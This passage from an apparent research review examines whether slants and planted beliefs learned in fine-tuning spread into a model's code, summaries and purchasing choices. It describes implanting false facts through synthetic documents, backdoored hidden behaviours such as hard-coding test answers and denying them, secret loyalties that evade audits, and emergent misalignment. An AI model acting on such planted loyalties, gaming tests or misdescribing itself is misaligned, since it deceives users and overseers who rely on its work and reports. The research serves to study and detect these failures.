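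The researchers compared three methods of implanting a claim in a model. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model trained on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that were consistent with the claim. The second method put the claim in the model's standing instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The third, AlphaEdit, directly altered the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact, such as cakes to a temperature.

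The model was never asked about the claim itself. In one group of tasks, it had tools and a realistic job, such as writing the code for a smart oven or building a web page with a baking recipe. A second group of questions concerned consequences of the claim, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. A third called for rough estimates, such as what bakeries should budget for maintenance, which depends partly on how hot their ovens run.

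Document training and standing instructions both made the model use most of the planted claims in its work, though the most absurd claims were harder to plant. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. A textbook passage about cakes looks nothing like a request for oven software, so the success of document training is good evidence that what a model learns from one kind of text can affect the code and other practical work it produces.

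It is less clear how often the claims changed the work. A judge decided whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues excluded responses that clearly fitted neither. The published rates therefore measure how often the model got the temperature wrong only among responses that revealed one. Some of the claims also concerned events after the model's training data ended, and the original model already often favoured the false version of those.

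The two successful methods differed mainly when someone challenged the model. In one test, its instructions said it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned claims planted by instruction but mostly kept those planted by documents, except for some of the least plausible. The firm's manager would rarely argue with her assistant about a web form, so she might notice little difference between the two methods in everyday work.

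The model's stated view of the gravity claim also differed from the one it applied. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text.

The model also tended to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions when training left out the web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document. Training on different kinds of document carried over better to new tasks than training on many paraphrases of one description.

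Most tasks don't require a political opinion in the way that baking instructions require an oven temperature. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, not beliefs about what is right or good. The two can overlap, though. If a firm trained a model on answers that falsely said workers' cooperatives deliver late, the model, acting as a purchasing agent, might avoid cooperatives because of that claim, without having learned any general dislike of them. None of the three methods used chat answers, so these experiments don't show whether such answers would plant the fact as effectively.

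### Hidden behaviours in code and summaries

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared training on documents with training on chat examples. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

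Several of the behaviours affect work as well as conversation. One model summarises information in ways that promote itself. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that contains the expected test answers and presents it as a full solution. Others invent sources on AI safety or write flawed scoring rules for training other models. The researchers tested each model in 50 short conversations designed to draw out its behaviour, and an LLM judge scored the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

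The models that learned from transcripts were shown this behaviour in training. The other models learned from documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the documents were enough to produce the behaviour when the instructions told the model it was PRISM-4. They then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviours, and this round included 1,000 transcripts that demonstrated each behaviour, so the finished document-trained models had also seen examples. The document-trained versions from before that round look like a better test of whether documents alone produce behaviour that training never showed.

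When an automated questioner pressed those earlier versions, all the document-trained models frequently described their hidden behaviour. Most of the transcript-trained models didn't do so reliably, although they had learned to show it. This may be because reading about a behaviour gives a model words to describe it that learning from examples doesn't. The office assistant learned its slant from examples, so asking it whether it has one may be an especially poor test.

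General questions can also miss a slant. One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific laws. An AI investigator whose only tool was chatting with one document-trained version of the model identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts.

AuditBench measured the strength of each behaviour only in situations meant to trigger it. To test whether a behaviour carries over to other tasks, an experimenter could take a model trained to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions and ask it to summarise a trade dispute or choose between a Russian and a Turkish supplier.

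### Secret loyalties

That pro-Russian model is a mild example of a secret loyalty, in which someone deliberately makes a model serve a particular person or organisation without disclosing it. Kwon and colleagues argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that researchers have neglected this danger. The accompanying *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) classifies such loyalties by when they become active and how many kinds of action they can produce. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action in response to one trigger, while a model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every task and choose for itself how to help the person or organisation it serves.

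A broad loyalty would have to carry over to outputs that training never showed, because nobody can supply a training example for every summary, program and purchase in which the principal might have a stake. The agenda says that researchers have built narrow loyalties, but leaves open whether current methods can produce broad ones.

In the main experiment so far, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage users, under narrow conditions, to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of one politician. Audits that could only examine the models' responses usually failed to detect the loyalty. The training directly targeted what the models write to users, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same loyalty would affect a news summary or a supply order.

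The agenda also cites a deployed product, xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Looking something up is an action, so the case shows that a model can favour one person's views while gathering information as well as in its final answer. But nobody has shown that training on slanted chat answers caused this behaviour.

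How models generalise is poorly understood, which is also a problem for anyone trying to train a secret loyalty into one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a model trained to be loyal may behave in unintended ways outside its training data, which could make the loyalty harder to install reliably.

### Documents and chat answers

Most of the evidence that an implanted aim or fact can reach new outputs comes from models that learned at least partly from documents. Llama needed documents because the reward model's biases were arbitrary. Chat answers that put chocolate in recipes, however many there were, could not have taught it which variable names a reward model favours in Python.

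A political slant might carry into other outputs without special documents, because ordinary training text already links low-tax arguments with particular newspapers and parties. Training on chat answers could then be enough to make a model act on those links. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it.

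## Why would a slant reach some kinds of work and not others?

If ordinary text links arguments for low taxes with certain newspapers and parties, a model trained on such arguments might start to write like someone who makes them. That person would have opinions about suppliers as well as taxes, so the slant should appear in all the model's work. The results so far are less consistent than that, and there are four other possible explanations. The slant may fade as the work becomes less like the training examples. It may appear only when something in the prompt triggers it. It may appear only where the work leaves a choice. Or fine-tuning may have made the model perform worse, which an observer mistakes for a slant.

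### A kind of person

During the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of people the way each writer would. Fine-tuning it on 200 right-leaning economics answers may mainly strengthen a conservative character it can already imitate, including that character's other traits.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for characters like this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice and turned each one up while the original model was writing. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the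 original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, so the feature helps to cause the behaviour.

Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm or satire, though, so they don't all represent a single villainous character. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, while turning up one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

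Zhang and colleagues found something comparable for politics. They used the six topics from Chen and colleagues' data, and for each topic they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same model. They then compared the activity a of each neuron (one of the network's small computing units) in the two versions, over all the pieces of text in the answers:

score = √[average of (a_right − a_left)²].

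About 4.35% of the neurons scored highly on all six topics, and Zhang and colleagues call these general political neurons. Another 0.65% scored highly on a particular topic but not on all six. When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-tuned model into the original, left-leaning one, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of one topic's neurons mainly moved the answers on that topic.

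Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning also reduced the spread. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift on topics outside the training fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. (Zhang and colleagues report 20.6%, which seems to come from subtracting one figure from the other.) The general neurons therefore account for some of the spread, but two-thirds of it remained when they were frozen. Most of these neurons are in the layers nearest the output, so they may affect the choice of words more than anything like a worldview. The experiment also tested only opinions, using a prompt that asked for a political leaning.

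If a model plays a person, its work should reflect that person's leanings. A conservative character would recommend conservative newspapers, keep the deficit figure in a budget summary and perhaps pass over a workers' cooperative when ordering paper. But someone who wants lower taxes has no reason to write a less secure web form. On this explanation, a political slant would not affect most code, and only a hostile or careless character would make it worse.

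A model with a consistent character should also describe itself accurately. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which one it resembled. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice picked the badly behaved system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the well-behaved one every time, although they also gave harmful answers. When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, 65% were harmful for the insecure-code model, 97% for the security model and 92% for the legal model.

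The models also had to choose which of two answers they would be more likely to give, one of which was their own. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time.

A dishonest character might deny its faults too, so the denials don't rule out a persona. But it isn't obvious why training on bad legal advice would lead a model to deny its faults when training on bad medical advice doesn't. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the internal patterns for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost unrelated, which suggests that training can change one without the other. A slant could therefore affect the office assistant's orders even if the assistant sincerely presents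 itself as neutral.

The OpenAI experiments found a similar difference between chat answers and code. The team took a model trained on insecure code and repaired it with either secure code or correct health advice. Both repairs left its chat answers nearly free of misalignment, but the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

### Distance from the training task

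A model may also learn a way of doing a particular job. Training it to argue for low taxes changes the parts of the network that produce arguments, and other work changes only to the extent that it uses those parts.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of the work from the type of work. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising a passage). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts, each with a sound answer and a harmful one. A harmful summary leaves out the passage's warnings and presents a risky course as sensible, much as a slanted budget summary might leave out the paragraph about the lost benefit.

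The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on harmful answers from one combination of subject and task at a time, then tested each resulting model on all 12 combinations. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge found it harmful and coherent. In all three models, misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks, and it was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. It spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

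The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers that student models gave in a follow-up experiment with Llama. Each student started as a fresh copy of the original model and learned to match a harmful teacher model's word probabilities on 240 other prompts, after a filter had removed the teacher's bad answers. Askin and colleagues found that the students misbehave in much the same places as their teachers, but less often.

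| What the teacher learned to do badly | Medical advice | Finance advice | Finance critique | Medical summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 85.8 | 63.5 | 42.2 | 18.0 |
| Finance critique | 31.3 | 46.0 | 65.5 | 31.0 |
| Medical summaries | 26.2 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 30.8 |

In the first row, the rate falls from 85.8% to 63.5% when only the subject changes, and to 18.0% when only the task changes, from medical advice to medical summaries. We would expect this if carry-over fades as the task becomes less familiar.

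The last column doesn't fit so well. The student produced bad medical summaries 30.8% of the time when its teacher had learned to write them, and 31.0% of the time when its teacher had learned to write bad finance critiques, which differ in both subject and task. Summaries may be harder to corrupt. The training examples may also contribute, because the researchers accepted milder harmful answers for summaries than for the other tasks.

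A toy version of the experiment shows that a change can spread in this way without the model imitating a character. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on invented sequences of symbols, with no text about people, so it can't have been imitating a person. Each task had a main rule for picking items from a sequence, such as the last item or the most frequent one, and an alternative rule that stood in for misbehaviour. The model first learned to follow the main rules. After ten small training steps on the alternative rule for one task in one domain, it used that rule 84 to 93 percentage points more often for the same task in all five domains, including one that was almost entirely different. The rise was 59 to 78 points in a similar task and about zero in an unrelated one.

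If carry-over depends on how closely a task resembles chat, recommendations should show the most, followed by summaries, then code and tool calls. All four tasks in the grid take a single message and return a few paragraphs of prose, so filling in a web form or placing a supply order is less like chat than any of them. But when Anthropic trained Claude on ethical advice that contained no tool use, Claude behaved much better as an agent. Resemblance can explain that only if deciding whether to break a rule counts as the same task in both settings. That makes the explanation hard to test, because anyone can redefine the task after seeing the result.

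### Something in the prompt

A slant may also depend on the prompt. If all the slanted training examples shared a feature, such as a subject or format, the model may have learned to show the slant only when a prompt has that feature.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models that had passed the usual tests could still give misaligned answers when questions resembled their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were harmful. All the harmful recipes shared a theme that the others lacked. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to touch on the theme, the model gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time on the three questions they highlight.

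The effect was much larger when training mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the standing instructions asked for answers laid out like code. With 20% insecure code, the rate for code-like answers was 22.3%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%. Training on harmless chat afterwards didn't fully solve the problem. After 10,000 such examples, models could still look well behaved on standard questions and misbehave when the prompt resembled the code training.

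These results also cast some doubt on repairs that look complete. Askin and colleagues brought misalignment close to zero with harmless examples from almost any subject and task, much as the OpenAI team had. Dubiński and colleagues would want the repaired models tested again with prompts that resemble the original bad data. The OpenAI team's measurements give some reason to do so. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became more active even though the chat test still found no misalignment.

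If context switches a slant on, the type of work matters less than what the prompt contains. The firm's assistant might summarise a football match fairly but write a lopsided summary of the budget story, because that story resembles the economics questions from training. It might favour one supplier when ordering tax software but not when ordering paper. The slant would affect its code only if the request involved something like the training material, such as a form for claiming a benefit. The format could also switch the slant on or off, so a purchasing agent might behave differently when its instructions read like an economics exam.

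This explanation matters most when slanted answers make up a small part of a larger dataset, as they would in most real training. Graham and colleagues found that mixing the right-leaning economics answers with an equal number of ordinary ones left almost no shift on other topics. The slant may have weakened overall, or the model may have learned to apply it only to economics.

### Room for choice

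A slant may appear more often in tasks that have many acceptable answers. A manager who asks for a charity recommendation would accept many different charities, whereas a programmer can run the model's code through a unit test, a small program that checks for one correct result. This explanation is a hypothesis with only partial evidence.

The S-shaped curve from the purchasing example shows how it might work. Suppose a model chooses option A with probability

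P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + s)),

where g is how much better A is for the task and s is the strength of the slant towards it. If the two options are equally good, g is 0, and a slant of 0.4 raises the share of A from 50% to 60%. If A is clearly right and the model would choose it 98.2% of the time anyway, the same slant raises the share only to 98.8%. A test with correct answers could easily miss a slant that would decide one purchase in ten.

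Askin and colleagues come closest to testing the idea. Claude Opus 4.7 was given only the prompts and sorted all 240 by how easily each could lead to an answer that was harmful but still made sense. The researchers kept the numbers equal across the four tasks. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the models misbehaved more often on prompts that could more easily lead to such answers. The highest group included an open complaint about a husband, and the lowest included a list of cooking rules to check. Because the labels measure the opportunity for harm, the prompts would have to be labeled again to study a political slant. A request to choose between two news sites, for example, offers little opportunity for harm but plenty for political slant.

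Room for choice could explain why models' preferences strongly affected donation advice but not their success as agents, though it probably isn't the whole explanation. On Slama and colleagues' reading questions, the accuracy of the model they call C varied by 0.6 points with its preferences. On the same curve, that is a slant of about 0.06, which would move an evenly balanced choice by less than 2 points. A slant that weak could hardly have made the same model's donation choices follow its preferences almost perfectly. Distance may also matter, since the donation question was close to a direct question about the model's preferences.

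On this hypothesis, recommendations and purchases should show the largest slant when the options are about equally good. Summaries should show some, because a summariser has to leave something out, but less when the passage is short and has one main point. Code that has to pass tests should show little in the parts the tests cover, but a slant could still appear in parts they may not cover, such as the default settings, labels or security of a web form.

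### Damage

Fine-tuning can also make a model less careful or less capable, so it might write worse code even without a slant. The rise in flagged code after training on benign comments is some evidence for this.

Damage from fine-tuning can look like a change of character. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless data written by people, which contained no bad advice for the model to imitate. After five to ten training steps, its answers became slightly incoherent and some were misaligned.

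Other results show that a model can become misaligned without a general decline. The model trained on recipes, which misbehaved only when a question touched on the theme, did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one version of the toy experiment, almost every answer followed either the main rule or the alternative one, so training had replaced one consistent behaviour with another. Neither experiment tested code or tool use, so damage there is still possible.

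Damage should affect the hardest work most. Code would contain more mistakes for every customer, and long agent jobs would go wrong more often. Summaries would drop facts from both sides. Recommendations would become less suitable but wouldn't consistently favour one side, unless the model had started defaulting to the most familiar name. Damage may also explain the extra leaks by the pro-American models.

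### Telling the explanations apart

Many of the existing results fit more than one explanation. Training on the economics answers shifted the model's views on health and criminal justice, which could mean that it had adopted a conservative persona. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions and set the same kind of task, so explanations based on distance or context would predict the same shift. Answers in a friendly assistant tone may have had a weaker effect because they reveal less about the kind of person who wrote them, or because they are so close to the model's usual style that training on them changes the model less.

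The left-tuned model and the neutral control are already enough to distinguish damage from the other four explanations, because only a real slant would move the left-tuned and right-tuned models in opposite directions.

Adding a cue tests the context explanation against those based on persona, distance and room for choice. The agent chooses twice between the same two suppliers, one of them a cooperative, for the same order of paper. In one of the two runs, the messages it has to read first include an unrelated note about tax policy. The task and the options stay the same, so only the context explanation predicts that the agent chooses the other supplier when the note is there and is equally likely to choose either when it isn't.

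An experiment could test distance against the other two explanations, persona and room for choice, by changing the task while keeping the choice equally open. The model could choose between two equally good offers first in a chat answer, then by filling in an order form, and finally by placing the order with tools. If distance is responsible, the slant should shrink at each step, but under the other two explanations it should stay about the same. The experimenter would have to keep the wording as similar as possible, since changing the format might also remove a cue.

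The persona and room-for-choice explanations are the hardest to separate, because a persona also needs room to act. One test is to ask the model which of two bids, one of them from a cooperative, is cheaper after delivery and discounts, using sums it can do. Suppose a model tuned to the right makes more errors when the cooperative's bid is slightly cheaper than when it is more expensive, and the control model doesn't. The slant would then have affected a task that left no room for choice. Finding no errors would be less informative, because an honest conservative would also get the sums right.

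An experimenter could test the persona explanation more directly by resetting the general political neurons to their original activity in a right-tuned model while it recommends a newspaper, summarises the budget story and orders paper. If the slant fell in all three tasks, the same internal change would be causing it in each, as the persona explanation requires. If it fell only in the newspaper recommendation, the slant in the summary and the order would have to come from something else.
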